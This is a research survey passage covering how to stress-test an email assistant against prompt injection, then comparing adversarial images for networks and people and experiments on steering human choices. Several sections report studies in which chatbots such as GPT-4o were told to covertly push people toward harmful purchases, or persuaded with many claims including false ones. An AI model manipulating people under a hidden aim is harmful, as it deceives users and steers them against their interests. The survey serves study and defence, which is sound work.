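A company that wants to know whether its email assistant can withstand prompt injection should first write down the threat model, including which emails an attacker can send and how often they can try.

The test scenarios should be new and private, so that the model can't have learned them in training. Gray Swan, for instance, published its competition's testing software without most of the attacks. Scenarios also become less useful over time, so the company would need new ones after each major change to the model or its tools.

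The testers should know how the defence works and have enough time and computing power to adapt their attacks to it. Nasr and colleagues recommend using both skilled people and automated attacks, because people still find ways to attack language models that automated methods miss. The company should also check that an attack really worked and didn't just exploit a fault in the scoring.

The company should report more than a single success rate. It should give the rates after one attempt and after more, such as 10 and 200, and measure them directly, because estimates that assume independent attempts can be far off. It should list results for each scenario, since an average of 0.5% could mean a small risk in all of them or a serious risk in one. It should also count harmful actions separately, by severity, so that a few deleted inboxes are not hidden by many trivial errors.

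The test should also include legitimate requests, each worded in different ways and run several times. A comparison with the undefended assistant would show how much the defence reduces the assistant's usefulness.

Even if 1,000 independent attempts all fail, the company can be 95% confident only that attacks of that kind succeed less than 0.3% of the time. At a rate of 0.3%, an attacker would have an even chance of succeeding at least once in about 230 independent attempts. A new kind of attack might work far more often.

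## Whether adversarial images fool human vision

Szegedy and colleagues altered a picture of a school bus so that a network labelled it "ostrich", but people still see a school bus. The change was computed to fool a network, though, so a different small change might still fool a person. Since 2018, researchers have looked for such changes by showing people images computed to fool networks. Some of these images affect what people report, but whether they count as adversarial examples for people depends on how strictly one defines the term.

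### What would count as fooling a person

The strictest definition, from Wichmann and Geirhos's *Are Deep Neural Networks Adequate Behavioural Models of Human Visual Perception?* (2023), is the machine-learning definition of a targeted attack, applied unchanged to people. Human vision would have adversarial examples in this sense if an attacker could take any image, pick any other category, and make a person report that category by changing the image very slightly.

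Wichmann and Geirhos give the example of a photograph of bananas. A standard attack that changes each pixel value by at most 0.01 (the ℓ∞ limit), or about 2.5 of the 255 brightness steps, makes a network label the bananas "baseball", "power drill" or "African crocodile". They conjecture that no change of this size would make a person see a crocodile, but admit that, strictly speaking, nobody knows. They say they would be proved wrong if people looked straight at the altered photograph for at least 100 to 200 milliseconds, had to choose between "banana" and "crocodile", and picked "crocodile".

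Visual illusions don't meet this definition because each one works only with a particular picture. The Necker cube, a line drawing that seems to flip between two orientations, is ambiguous because of how its lines are arranged, and nobody knows how to give a photograph of bananas the same ambiguity with a tiny change. A blurry photograph that many people misidentify doesn't qualify either, because it is simply hard to recognize. Nor does camouflage, since a moth that looks like bark differs greatly from one that stands out, and a bird that overlooks the camouflaged moth hasn't seen a different object chosen by an attacker.

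Without the size limit, an attacker might replace the bananas with a photograph of a crocodile, and anyone who answered "crocodile" would be right. It is harder to check that a change hasn't altered the right answer when testing people than when testing networks, because researchers usually decide that a network is wrong by asking people what the picture shows. If people themselves see a crocodile, however long they look, it isn't obvious who could correct them.

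Wichmann and Geirhos base their conjecture mainly on people's reliance on shape. In one experiment they review, people saw pictures for 200 milliseconds each that combined the shape of one object with the texture of another, such as a cat with an elephant's skin. People almost always named the shape, while networks trained on ImageNet favoured the texture in 57% to 83% of cases. A change of 2.5 brightness steps can't noticeably move an outline, so it shouldn't affect people much. Some newer networks rely more on shape, but in a 2021 comparison of 52 networks, even those relied on texture considerably more than people did.

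### Brief glimpses

In *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018) gave people very little time to look at each image. They computed each perturbation against ten networks at once to make it more likely to transfer. They also blurred the networks' input the way the eye blurs everything outside the centre of gaze.

Each of the 38 participants saw a picture for 63 milliseconds (71 in some sessions), followed by a rapid series of random black-and-white patterns that interrupted further processing. The participant then chose between cat and dog, spider and snake, or broccoli and cabbage. The perturbation changed pixel values by up to 32 brightness steps, which is enough to notice, but a person with unlimited time would generally still give the same answer as for the unaltered picture.

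To test whether the perturbation caused mistakes just by making the picture worse, the researchers also tried adding it upside down, which keeps the amount of distortion but breaks its match with the photograph. On two networks that they had not used to compute the attack, the flipped version changed fewer than 1.5% of predictions, while the unflipped version succeeded in 57% to 89% of cases. Most people were also less accurate with the unflipped version than with the flipped one: 22 of the 35 who judged cats and dogs, 16 of the 24 who judged spiders and snakes, and 23 of the 32 who judged the vegetables.

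In another condition, neither answer was correct. A participant might see an image of an aeroplane perturbed towards "dog" and have to choose between "cat" and "dog". The changes in this condition were up to 40 steps, and people in all three groups picked the attacker's category more often than chance. Poor image quality can't explain this, because it would not favour either wrong answer.

The effect on accuracy was modest. *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* (Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues, 2023) reports an experiment with the same design and numbers of participants. Error rates were roughly 4 to 9 percentage points higher with the proper perturbation than with the flipped one. When 50 other people judged cats and dogs without a time limit, they got 13.5% of the adversarial pictures wrong, compared with 8.9% of the controls. Veerabadran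 and colleagues acknowledge that changes this large may hide details people need to tell the two animals apart.

Wichmann and Geirhos object that people saw the images so briefly that they could barely recognise them, and got only about 75% of the choices right to begin with. The categories in each pair were also similar. A perturbation that sways a difficult choice between a spider and a snake may have no effect on someone who can clearly see a banana.

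### Guessing the machine's answer

In *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, Zhou and Firestone (2019) tested whether people can work out how a fooled network labelled an image. They recruited 1,800 people for eight experiments and asked most of them to guess the label a machine had given each picture. The picture stayed on the screen until the participant answered. In half of the experiments, the pictures were 48 abstract patterns that a network had labelled as familiar objects with high confidence, such as a round golden blob labelled a bagel. The others used images such as coloured static, altered digits and photographs with a small patch of noise in one corner.

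When participants chose between the network's label and a random one, they agreed with the network 74% of the time, compared with 50% expected from guessing. Zhou and Firestone reported that 88% of participants agreed with the network more often than chance when choosing among all 48 labels.

That second figure is easy to misread. Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers (2020), in *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, reanalysed the data and found that the average participant agreed with the network on only 10% of the pictures, compared with 2% for guessing. The original count included everyone who matched the network on at least two of the 48 pictures, plus half of those who matched it on exactly one. Someone guessing at random has a 26% chance of at least two matches and a 37% chance of exactly one, so this method would report about 45% agreement even if every participant guessed.

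Dujmović and colleagues then chose ten of the patterns and made the alternatives harder to rule out. A network called one glowing orange curve a volcano, and participants had to choose between "volcano", "lighter", "missile" and "table lamp", all of which can involve such a curve. Participants agreed with the networks 28.5% of the time, barely above the 25% expected from guessing, compared with 49.8% when the alternatives were random. The networks had been more than 99% confident with all 1,000 categories available. People were evidently using colours and simple forms to rule out labels that didn't fit.

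Even at face value, the original result concerns what people can infer rather than what they see. Zhou and Firestone point out that a cloud can look like a dog without looking as if it *is* a dog. They also doubt that anyone could find the gibbon in the well-known altered panda. The altered digits in their study come closer to the strict definition, since each began as an ordinary handwritten digit. Participants had to pick a digit other than the original. In the reanalysis, their agreement with the network was 16%, compared with the 11% expected from guessing.

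### Unlimited viewing and a very small bias

In their main experiments, Veerabadran and colleagues used much smaller perturbations, limited to 2, 4, 8 or 16 brightness steps, and let people look for as long as they liked. About 390 people took part in each experiment. On every trial, they saw two versions of the same photograph side by side and chose the one that looked more like a given category.

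The most informative version of this test used perturbations towards two different categories. For instance, participants might see two copies of a photograph of an omelette, one perturbed towards "cat" and the other towards "truck". In some blocks of trials they had to say which looked more like a cat, and in others which looked more like a truck. Their choices shifted with the question, in the direction that the networks predicted. A preference for the sharper or less distorted copy can't explain this shift, because it would have led people to choose the same copy for both questions.

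The bias was detectable even at a limit of 2 steps, when people chose the expected picture 52% of the time. A network not used to compute the perturbations chose it 85.3% of the time.

A simple model gives an idea of how far apart these figures are. Suppose each picture gives the viewer an impression of how cat-like it is, and this impression varies randomly with a standard deviation of σ. If the perturbation raises the average impression by m, the viewer chooses the expected picture with probability

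Φ(m / (σ√2))

where Φ converts a number of standard deviations into a share of a bell curve. A rate of 52% then corresponds to m = 0.07σ, and 85.3% to m = 1.48σ, which is about 21 times as much. The average could also hide a mixture. If people noticed a real difference on 4% of trials and guessed on the rest, they would also choose the expected picture 52% of the time.

In either case, the omelette still looks like an omelette. Comparing two nearly identical pictures can reveal a tiny shift because nothing else distinguishes them. When people name a single picture, they go mainly by the object they see, and a shift of 0.07σ towards "cat" is far too small to matter. Veerabadran and colleagues found that people made few mistakes classifying single pictures, even at 16 steps.

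The result still shows that people respond to some of the patterns that mislead networks. Two quite different network designs produced perturbations that biased people. The researchers conclude that networks and people probably share this sensitivity because both have learned the statistics of natural images, not because the networks resemble the brain's anatomy. That fits the view of Ilyas and colleagues that many perturbations contain real features of the target category.

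### Perturbations from robust networks

Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023), in *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*, obtained far larger effects by attacking adversarially trained networks. Their 119 participants saw pictures one at a time for 200 milliseconds each, with no masking pattern afterwards, and chose among nine animal categories. The changes to each picture were limited to an ℓ2 norm of 30.

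When the attack was designed to cause any wrong answer, about 90% of responses no longer named the animal in the original photograph. When it targeted a particular animal, people chose that animal about 60% of the time, compared with 11% by chance. Perturbations of the same size from an ordinary network did not make people more likely to choose the target animal. Neither did blending the photograph with a real picture of that animal within the same limit on total change.

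The attack also worked when the starting image wasn't an animal. With photographs collected from the internet and social media, people chose the target 55% of the time. In follow-up tests, the disruption stayed about the same at viewing times from 100 to 800 milliseconds.

Robust networks may be better guides to human vision because they rely less on the most fragile features, and people are more likely to use the features that remain.

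This is the strongest evidence that human vision is vulnerable. Unlike people asked which of two omelettes looks more like a cat, these participants had the correct animal among their options, and most of them rejected it, often for the one the attacker had chosen. But they had to name one of nine animals and could not answer "none of these" or "a strange mixture", so a person who chose "bird" may have seen something less convincing than a photograph of a bird.

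### Whether a norm of 30 is small

For images of 224 by 224 pixels, the largest possible ℓ2 distance between two images is √150,528, or about 388. The table converts the limits in these experiments to that image size.

| Perturbation | Limit per value, in brightness steps | Largest possible ℓ2 norm |
|---|---|---|
| Proposed crocodile test | 2.5 | 3.9 |
| Veerabadran and colleagues, smallest | 2 | 3.0 |
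| Veerabadran and colleagues, largest | 16 | 24 |
| Gaziv and colleagues | None (20 if spread evenly) | 30 |
| Elsayed and colleagues, main test | 32 | 49 |

Gaziv and colleagues call their perturbations small for two reasons. Two ImageNet photographs are typically about 130 apart, more than four times the limit, and people reliably recognise objects after random changes with a norm of up to 30. The second reason is better, because the distance between two photographs is a poor guide to what they show, while the recognition result shows that the direction of a change matters to people as well as its size, as it does with networks.

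By the standard of the crocodile test, however, the perturbations were nearly eight times too large. The limit also applied only to the total change, so an attacker could concentrate it. If the change is confined to a tenth of the image's values, a norm of 30 allows each of them to change by about 62 brightness steps, enough to draw a visible beak or the edge of a wing. At the strict limit, the same method would probably have very little effect, because the most efficient network needed a norm of about 9 before people chose the target even 10% of the time, after a correction for careless answers.

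It is also unclear whether these people were wrong. Elsayed and colleagues could say their participants were fooled because the same pictures looked normal to anyone with more time. They warned that showing people had been fooled without a time limit would require a better way to establish the right answer than asking people. If a perturbation adds features of a bird that remain visible on a longer look, "bird" may be a fair description of the new picture, even though it began as a photograph of a dog.

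The result therefore doesn't refute Wichmann and Geirhos's conjecture, but it makes the contrast between people and machines less absolute. People are far more robust than an ordinary network. But the perturbations needed to fool them were only about twice as large as those that had the same effect on a second robust network, which suggests that people differ from that network in degree.

### Images that divide robust networks

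If robust networks can find changes that alter what people see, they may also categorise images as people do. Reznik and colleagues tested this with controversial stimuli, which are images optimised to make two models disagree. Earlier work with small, simple pictures had found that people usually agreed with a robust network over an ordinary one. When two robust networks disagreed, though, the pictures were often unrecognisable, so people's answers meant little.

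To get pictures that people could classify, Reznik and colleagues used an image generator:

1. Take two of four robust classifiers and give each a different target, such as "lion" for one and "race car" for the other.
2. Search the generator's inputs for an image that each classifier confidently assigns to its own target. The search needs only the classifiers' outputs and no gradients.
3. Repeat this for all six pairs of classifiers and all 56 ordered pairs of targets from eight categories, and keep three images for each combination. This gives 1,008 images.
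4. Show each image to ten people, who choose between the two targets and say how certain they are.

The 60 participants had no time limit. Each classifier agreed with people's choices 48.6% to 51.3% of the time on the images built against it, close to the 50% expected by chance. The majority answer among the other people who saw the same image matched a participant's choice 85.0% to 86.8% of the time. Even when all ten people who saw an image agreed, the classifiers matched their answer only about 50% of the time.

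Part of this result follows from the design. The two classifiers gave opposite answers on every image, so exactly one of them matched whichever category a person chose, and the four scores had to average 50%. Individual scores could still have been far from 50%. A classifier that drew its categories where people do would have scored about 86%, and its opponents would have done badly, but none of the four stood out in this way.

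The comparison with other people is also slightly unfair, because nobody had optimised the images against a person. A better comparison uses 17 other robust classifiers that weren't used to make the images. These agreed with individual participants 67.3% of the time on average, while participants agreed with each other 81.3% of the time. So robust classifiers disagree with people more than people disagree with each other, though they do much better than chance when the images don't target them. Among the 17, classifiers with higher robust accuracy did not agree more closely with people, but a moderate relationship could easily go undetected in such a small group.

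These findings are compatible with those of Gaziv and colleagues. A robust classifier can learn from images close to natural photographs that a beak indicates a bird, and still differ from people in how it classifies an odd shape very unlike any photograph. The noise-like images that Salvatore and colleagues obtained from robust networks fit this explanation.

### Recordings from the visual cortex

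Brain recordings from monkeys can show whether a perturbation affects neural activity even when it doesn't change behaviour. Most of this work is on the inferior temporal cortex, a late stage of visual processing where many cells respond to particular kinds of object.

Veerabadran and colleagues describe a 2020 experiment by Yuan and colleagues, who trained a network to reproduce the responses of face-selective cells in macaques. They used the network to alter pictures towards a target category, for instance to make the cells respond to a human face as if it were a monkey's. Both monkeys and people responded to the altered pictures as the network predicted. But the changes were easy to see, so the experiment isn't evidence about tiny perturbations.

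Guo and colleagues came closer to that question in 2022. According to Gaziv and colleagues, they used robust networks to find very small image changes to which individual recording sites in monkeys' visual cortex were unexpectedly sensitive. The sites were about as sensitive as single units in the corresponding layers of a robust network. Reznik and colleagues report that a 2026 study by Prince and colleagues found that images computed with robust networks controlled the activity of cells in monkeys better than those computed with ordinary networks.

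The monkey recordings make it less likely that the eye or the early visual system simply filters out every small perturbation. Veerabadran and colleagues cite a brain-scan study that also suggests this, in which people's early visual cortex responded differently to adversarial perturbations than to random noise. But an effect on one cell doesn't show that the monkey was fooled. An animal's judgement presumably depends on many cells, and a perturbation that strongly affects one may leave most of the others unchanged.

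### What nobody has tested

No one can compute gradients through a human brain, so all of these experiments computed images with networks and relied on the attacks transferring to people. A failed attack is therefore weak evidence that human vision is robust, since the network may only have been a poor substitute for the person. Several defences for image classifiers also looked strong until someone found a way around their hidden gradients.

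Elsayed and colleagues leave two possibilities open. People with enough time to look may be more robust than standard image classifiers, perhaps because the brain has many feedback connections that these classifiers lack. Or people may be just as vulnerable, but to attacks that researchers can't find using such classifiers.

Estimating the gradient by asking people questions is impractical. If changing a single value in an image biased a person's choices to 52%, as the whole perturbation did in the smallest condition of Veerabadran and colleagues, separating 52% from 50% by two standard errors would take about 2,500 judgements. Doing that for each of the image's 150,528 values would take 376 million judgements, or about 12 years at one per second without a break. A single value would actually have far less effect, and people's answers also change with practice, fatigue and whatever they have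 just seen.

A more practical route is to train a network to imitate one person and then attack the network. Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tried something like this with ambiguous handwritten digits in *Synthesizing Images on Perceptual Boundaries of ANNs*. They had 18 people label about 500 images each, fitted a separate network to each person, and generated new digits that one member of a pair of people should read as, say, a 3 and the other as a 7. Compared with images from the first round, the share of trials in which one person gave each of the two intended answers, in either order, rose by about 3%. Within those trials, the share in which each person gave the answer meant for them rose by about 12%.

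These gains are small, and the method generated whole images, many of them ambiguous, instead of altering clear photographs. But the networks had only a few hundred answers from each person. It isn't known how much better such attacks would become with tens of thousands, or whether images that fool one person would also fool others.

Theory doesn't settle the matter either. Veerabadran and colleagues cite an argument by Ford and colleagues that any classifier with many inputs, human or machine, that makes mistakes on noisy images must also make mistakes on images close to ordinary ones. People do make mistakes on noisy images, but the argument, like the result on the two spheres, concerns the nearest error of any kind. It might imply that some tiny change would make a person mistake one kind of lizard for another, but it doesn't imply that a tiny change to any picture of a banana could make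 a person see a crocodile.

None of the experiments described here met the conditions of the crocodile test. People saw some images too briefly and compared the omelette images in pairs. The perturbations from robust networks were too large, and all the targets in that study were animals. Its method could be reused with an ℓ∞ limit of 0.01 and unrelated objects as targets, ideally with networks fitted to the people who will see the pictures. If people still saw bananas, the conjecture would have survived a much harder test than any so far, although a better substitute for the human brain might still produce a perturbation that makes them see a crocodile.

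## Whether human judgement can be steered in the same way

Adversarial images target perception, but most people who want to mislead somebody target beliefs or choices, as advertisers and fraudsters have long done. Recent experiments measure how well a computer program can steer people's beliefs or choices, and one used a program trained in much the same way as attacks on machine-learning systems.

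### Reasons, lies, manipulation and nudges

Suppose an adviser wants a customer to choose a particular savings fund, and she truthfully tells him that it charges lower fees. If he chooses the fund for that reason, she has persuaded him with something that ought to affect his choice. She has not gamed him, just as a photographer does not game a classifier by taking a sharper picture.

If a financial adviser invents a low fee for a fund, she deceives her client. His reasoning may be sound and still lead him to the wrong fund, because it starts from a false claim. Deception mostly relies on claims the target can't check. The closest machine equivalent is a false statement planted in training data or in a document that a model reads.

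Manipulation is hard to define. *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation* (Sabour, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes it as covert influence in pursuit of a hidden objective, often by exploiting a person's biases and emotional weak points. For example, an adviser might say only true things but wait to say them until the customer is frightened about money. Manipulation is the closest match for an adversarial example because the attacker tailors the attack to a flaw in how the target processes information.

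A nudge is any feature of how a choice is presented that changes behaviour without removing options or altering incentives. *Mecha-nudges for Machines* (2026) takes this definition from Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein, who popularised the idea in 2008. A form that arrives with one fund already ticked is a nudge, and it may be a helpful one. People who follow it rely on a cue that is often, but not always, a good guide, much as a classifier relies on a shortcut. *A Dual-Process Perspective on Nudge Susceptibility in LLM-Based GUI Agents* (2026) points out that AI agents meet nudges during ordinary tasks because websites are full of them, whereas prompt injection requires someone to plant hostile text.

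Real cases often mix these. A phishing email lies about who sent it, and it may also rush the reader so that he doesn't check.

### An adversary trained on a model of people

In *Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making*, Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan (2020) built a program that worked out for itself how to steer people's choices. Such a program needs far more practice games than live volunteers could play, so they had it practise on an imitation:

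1. They recorded how people played a simple game when nobody was trying to steer them.
2. They trained a small recurrent neural network, which keeps a running summary of past events, to predict each person's next choice. These networks had at most ten units.
3. They froze the network and let a second program, the adversary, play against it again and again. The adversary controlled the network's rewards or what it saw next, and reinforcement learning favoured whatever brought the network's choices closer to the adversary's goal.
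4. They put the adversary in front of new people. In two of the three games, the imitation network followed each person's choices, and its running summary told the adversary what that person would probably do next.

Papernot and colleagues attacked MetaMind's image classifier in a similar way, by first training a substitute on its answers. In both cases, the attack could work only if the substitute resembled the real target closely enough.

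In the first game, people repeatedly chose between a square on the left and one on the right, and then saw either a smiling face, worth one cent, or a sad one. The adversary tried to make them prefer one side, the target. It couldn't reward the target more often, because it had to assign exactly 25 rewards to each side. But people saw only the result for the square they picked, so the adversary assigned the other side's rewards on turns when they were unlikely to pick it. If a player has a 10% chance of picking the other side when it holds a reward, and an 80% chance of picking the target when it holds one, they will collect about 20 of the target's 25 rewards and only two or three of the other side's.

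The 157 players chose the target side 70% of the time on average, compared with the 50% one might expect when both sides hold equal rewards. The imitation network chose it 76.4% of the time, so the attack was only slightly weaker against people than against the network.

The second game tested self-control. Players had to press the space bar at a common signal and hold back at a rare one, which came up in 10% of 350 trials. The adversary could change only the order of the signals, and it received no information about the person playing. The 139 people who played against it made 11.7 errors on average, compared with 9.5 when the order was random. It had moved more of the rare signals towards the end, when people make more errors, but kept them spread out so that players wouldn't become alert. The effect was small, at about two extra errors in 350 trials, but Dezfouli and colleagues excluded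 anyone with 32 errors or more, which may have hidden part of it.

The third was a ten-round game of trust. In each round, the player received 20 units and could give any part of them to the adversary. The experimenter tripled whatever the player gave, and the adversary could return none, a quarter, half, three quarters or all of the tripled amount. One adversary, trained to earn as much as possible, repaid generously at first, then cut its repayments sharply and returned nothing in the last round. It earned significantly more than a partner that repaid at random. Another, trained to make both sides' final earnings equal, produced a smaller gap in earnings than the random partner did.

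Not all of this counts as human error. Pressing the bar at the wrong signal is a mistake, but a player who kept choosing the square that had been rewarded was making sensible use of what he had seen. The adversary had selected the evidence the player saw, which makes the first game more like data poisoning than an adversarial image. The stakes were also tiny, so players had little reason to look for a pattern.

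The attack depended on how people learn. Dezfouli and colleagues also trained an adversary against Q-learning, a standard algorithm for learning from rewards. This adversary got Q-learning to choose the target 73.4% of the time, but it got the model that imitated human players to do so only 58.1% of the time.

### Advisers with a hidden aim

Sabour and colleagues tested whether conversation with an AI could steer people's decisions. Their 233 participants considered either three purchases, such as a fitness tracker, or three emotional problems, such as a conflict with a friend. Each decision came with four options, one good and three harmful in different ways. A harmful purchase might be a product that probably didn't exist, or a cheap one with costly subscription fees. Participants rated the options, talked to an AI adviser for at least ten turns and rated them again.

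All the advisers ran on GPT-4o and had information about the participant's personality. One had instructions to help, and another to steer the participant towards a particular harmful option without saying so. The third had the same hidden aim and a list of manipulation tactics from the psychological literature.

Participants switched to a harmful purchase in 28.3% of cases with the helpful adviser, and in 61.4% and 59.6% with the two manipulative ones. For emotional problems, the three rates were 12.8%, 42.3% and 41.5%. The paper's abstract reports two of the purchase rates differently, with 35.8% for the helpful adviser and 62.3% for the simpler manipulative one. With either set of figures, the hidden aim added roughly 27 to 33 percentage points. The list of tactics had no detectable further effect, which suggests that an ordinary chatbot needs no special expertise to steer people this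 way.

Most participants found the manipulative advisers helpful. In the purchase scenarios, 13.2% of those with the simpler manipulative adviser mentioned signs of a hidden motive, compared with 28.9% of those whose adviser had the list of tactics. Nobody had asked them about motives, so more may have noticed something. The choices were also hypothetical. A person who rates an imaginary weight-loss pill more highly after a chat has lost nothing, and might be more careful with real money.

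In *AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making*, Greubel, Guhling and Herweg (2026) asked participants to choose between two funds, one of which was strictly better than the other. The participants were setting up a savings plan based on a fictional stock index (University of Bayreuth, 2026). A chatbot that promoted the better fund raised the share of correct choices by more than 20 percentage points, and one that promoted the worse fund lowered it by almost 30. The chatbot influenced participants just as much when they learned that it came from a bank with an interest in the outcome. Paid human advisers also swayed people, but less.

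This is better evidence of a failure of judgement than a change in ratings is, because no difference in taste could make the worse fund the right choice. The effect in the other direction matters too, because people who take advice will do better with a good adviser and worse with a bad one, and they can't easily keep the benefit without the risk.

### Persuaders who never run out of facts

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI systems with skilled human persuaders. Across four experiments, 6,923 people had 18,978 text conversations. In the first three experiments, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100 before and after talking to either an AI system or a human, without being told which. The table shows how far each group of human persuaders moved opinion, compared with a non-political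 chat.

| Human persuaders | Shift in agreement, points | AI's lead, points |
|---|---|---|
| Random online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Winners of a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The debaters had chosen the topics, prepared for about eight hours and could win up to £1,000. For the coaching, they practised against the AI that had beaten them and looked at what it would have written in their place.

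Debaters typically wrote 54 words in 95 seconds, while the AI wrote 294 words in less than a second. The AI lost its lead over the coached debaters only when the researchers held it to about 55 words and 92 seconds. Under that limit, it also made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37.

Across the groups, the number of claims predicted the shift in opinion better than the number of accurate claims did. The share of a persuader's claims that were false was almost uncorrelated (0.05) with whether people felt the persuader had lied or made things up. People may treat a large number of arguments as a sign of a strong case, which would be a shortcut much like a classifier's. But more arguments also raise the chance that one of them suits the listener, and Hackenburg and colleagues can't tell these explanations apart.

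Someone who changes their mind about a disputed policy after learning 37 true facts has responded reasonably. But false claims seem to change people's minds about as effectively, which is worrying.

The fourth experiment measured behaviour by letting participants give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity increased the average gift by 6.6 pence, and the AI increased it by 21.3 pence.

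Most of the effect on opinions wore off. Among people who answered again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to a level too small to detect. Their effects on giving were no longer detectable after about four and a half months.

### The same nudges for people and agents

These experiments tested only how people respond. For *AI agents are sensitive to nudges*, Cherep, Maes and Singh (2026) gave 14 language models a game that people had played in an earlier study. A table shows how many prizes of each kind are in several baskets, but its cells are covered. The player can give up a few points to uncover a cell, and then chooses a basket. A good player uncovers just enough cells to choose well.

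The researchers added cues to the game. A default basket, which the player could accept at the start, was usually a good choice. A suggested basket was chosen at random, but the player saw one of its better prizes for free. In another version, one row of the game's table was cheaper to uncover than the rest, whether or not it held the most useful information. The results table shows how often people and models followed each cue.

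| Cue | People | Models that differed clearly from people |
|---|---|---|
| Default basket | 88% | 94% to 100% for seven models |
| Random basket suggested at the start | 35% | Higher for eight models |
| Random basket suggested after a first choice | 25% | 42% to 77% for many, but 7% for o3 Mini and 13% for Gemini 2.5 Flash |
| Cheaper row that wasn't the most useful | 57% | 83% to 100% for eight models |

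Defaults influenced people too. When there was no default, they picked the same basket only 51% of the time. But GPT-4o and three other models accepted the default every time, which suggests that they hardly assessed it. The strongest reasoning models, such as o3, GPT-5 and Claude 4.5 Sonnet, didn't differ significantly from people in these tests.

The last row is the least convincing. A lower price isn't a nudge by Thaler and Sunstein's definition, because it changes the player's incentives, and starting with the cheap cells may be partly sensible. The random suggestions are a fairer test of whether a player follows a cue of little value. With these suggestions, most models earned 137 to 166 points, while people earned 171 to 174.

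When offered a default, nearly all the models earned as much as people or slightly more. A developer who measured only earnings would have seen nothing wrong with a model that accepts whatever basket comes first.

More reasoning reduced the difference. With minimal reasoning, GPT-5 accepted the default 99% of the time and the early suggestion 64% of the time. Both rates fell as it reasoned more, but in the default game, low reasoning effort cost nearly 30 times as much as minimal effort, and medium effort cost more than 100 times as much. All 14 models are now at least a year old, and the game is far simpler than shopping on a real website.

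### How often employees click

Simulated phishing campaigns show how people respond to deception at work, when they aren't thinking about an experiment. *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice* (Ho, Mirian and colleagues, 2025) analyses eight months of these campaigns at UC San Diego Health, which sent fake phishing emails to more than 19,500 employees about once a month. Employees failed if they clicked the link.

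The wording of the phishing email strongly affected how many people clicked. Between 1% and 2% of recipients clicked on dull messages, and about 30% clicked on the most effective ones. The median click rate was 10%. More than 56% of employees clicked at least once during the study, so not clicking one month was weak evidence that an employee wouldn't click the next.

Some people were much easier to fool than others. SC Magazine UK's *Research* reports that one person clicked on all eight test emails. If each email had a 10% chance of fooling any given person, about one person in 100 million would click on all eight.

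The hospital randomly assigned employees to a group that saw an error page after clicking or to one of four groups that saw training material. Training lowered the average failure rate by only 2 percentage points. More than half of the training sessions ended within ten seconds, which probably explains much of why the effect was so small. Ho and colleagues also describe an earlier 15-month study of 14,000 employees that found no benefit from training.

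The median click rate of 10% is higher than the failure rate of the weakest agent in Gray Swan's prompt-injection competition, but the two figures measure different things. A click is only the first step towards harm, whereas most of the agents counted as failing only if they completed the harmful action. The hospital's emails were also fixed, while the competitors could keep improving their attacks. The comparison does at least show that a failure rate of a few percent, which sounds alarming for software, is ordinary for people doing office work.

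### What an attacker can do to a model but not to a person

An attacker can download an open model, try a million inputs, compute gradients and start afresh after every failure, but nobody can do this to a person. This is a difference in the attacker's access, and it is weak evidence of whether the model or the person reasons better. A company can remove much of that access by keeping its model private, limiting requests and closing suspicious accounts. Researchers would also find fewer weaknesses in image classifiers if they could show each one only a few hundred pictures a day.

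People also differ from machine-learning systems in that they remember the last attempt to steer them, which slightly changes how they respond to the next. In *Breaking the bonds of reinforcement* (Sundvall and Dyson, 2022), people played rock-paper-scissors against computer opponents. Players learned to exploit an opponent's weakness, even when that meant going against the habit of repeating a winning choice. When an opponent had no weakness, they played almost at random, which leaves an opponent little to exploit. The players in the first game of Dezfouli and colleagues had less chance to adapt, because the adversary showed them only the part of the results that served its aim.

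Memory protects people less when they don't realise they have been fooled, and the advice experiments suggest that they often don't. Suspicion didn't protect people from the bank's chatbot either, although they knew the bank had a stake. People also get tired, and the adversary in the self-control game exploited this without any information about the individual player. A language model doesn't get tired, but it usually has no memory of earlier conversations unless the surrounding software stores one.

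People also differ in their weaknesses, whereas copies of a model share all of them. An attack that works on one copy is about as likely to work on any other, although the same model may respond differently from one run to the next. Identical copies also help the defender, because a developer who fixes a model can update every copy, whereas the hospital had to train its employees one by one for an improvement of only 2 percentage points.

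Variety among people protects individuals better than it protects an organisation. An email that fools 10% of people will get about 1,950 clicks from 19,500 employees, and a thief may need only one. Reaching that many people now costs very little. Hackenburg and colleagues note that political campaigns send billions of text messages every election cycle.

Whether people or AI agents can consult someone else depends more on their circumstances than on how they think or what access the attacker has. A customer can ask a friend about a strange fund, and an agent can ask its user before it acts. None of the online experiments measured how much asking helps. Hospital employees could ask a colleague about an odd email, but this only helps those who already find it odd.

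By training a network to imitate people, an attacker can regain some of the access that is missing with human targets. The attacker can copy, reset and query the network without limit, and can use its gradients. The network that imitated players of the two-square game needed records from only 484 people, and the resulting attack worked on 157 others who were new to both programs. Lin, Bouneffouf and Cecchi (2022), in *Predicting human decision making in psychological tasks with recurrent neural networks*, also trained networks to predict people's moves in games. A company that runs a popular app could collect far more data than these researchers had, and it already controls the rewards that its users see.

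The same kind of model can help people defend against such steering. *Attractor Inversion*, by George, Iyer and colleagues, uses networks with only four units, small enough for a researcher to analyse how a schedule of rewards steers choices. It also proposes a way to check whether a system is covertly using its rewards to steer choices.

A network that imitates people is reliable only in situations its training data covers. This network learned from people whom nobody was steering, and an adversary may push it into situations those people never faced. Dezfouli and colleagues kept their networks small partly to limit this problem. The problem would probably be much worse for a conversation, in which a person can say anything, than for a choice between two squares.

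Sabour and colleagues gave general-purpose chatbots written instructions, as did Hackenburg and colleagues. Neither team trained an attack on a model of its participants. Hackenburg and colleagues published only 24 example conversations, partly because transcripts that record how far each person's opinion moved could be used to train more persuasive models.

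## What being easily fooled shows about reliability and understanding

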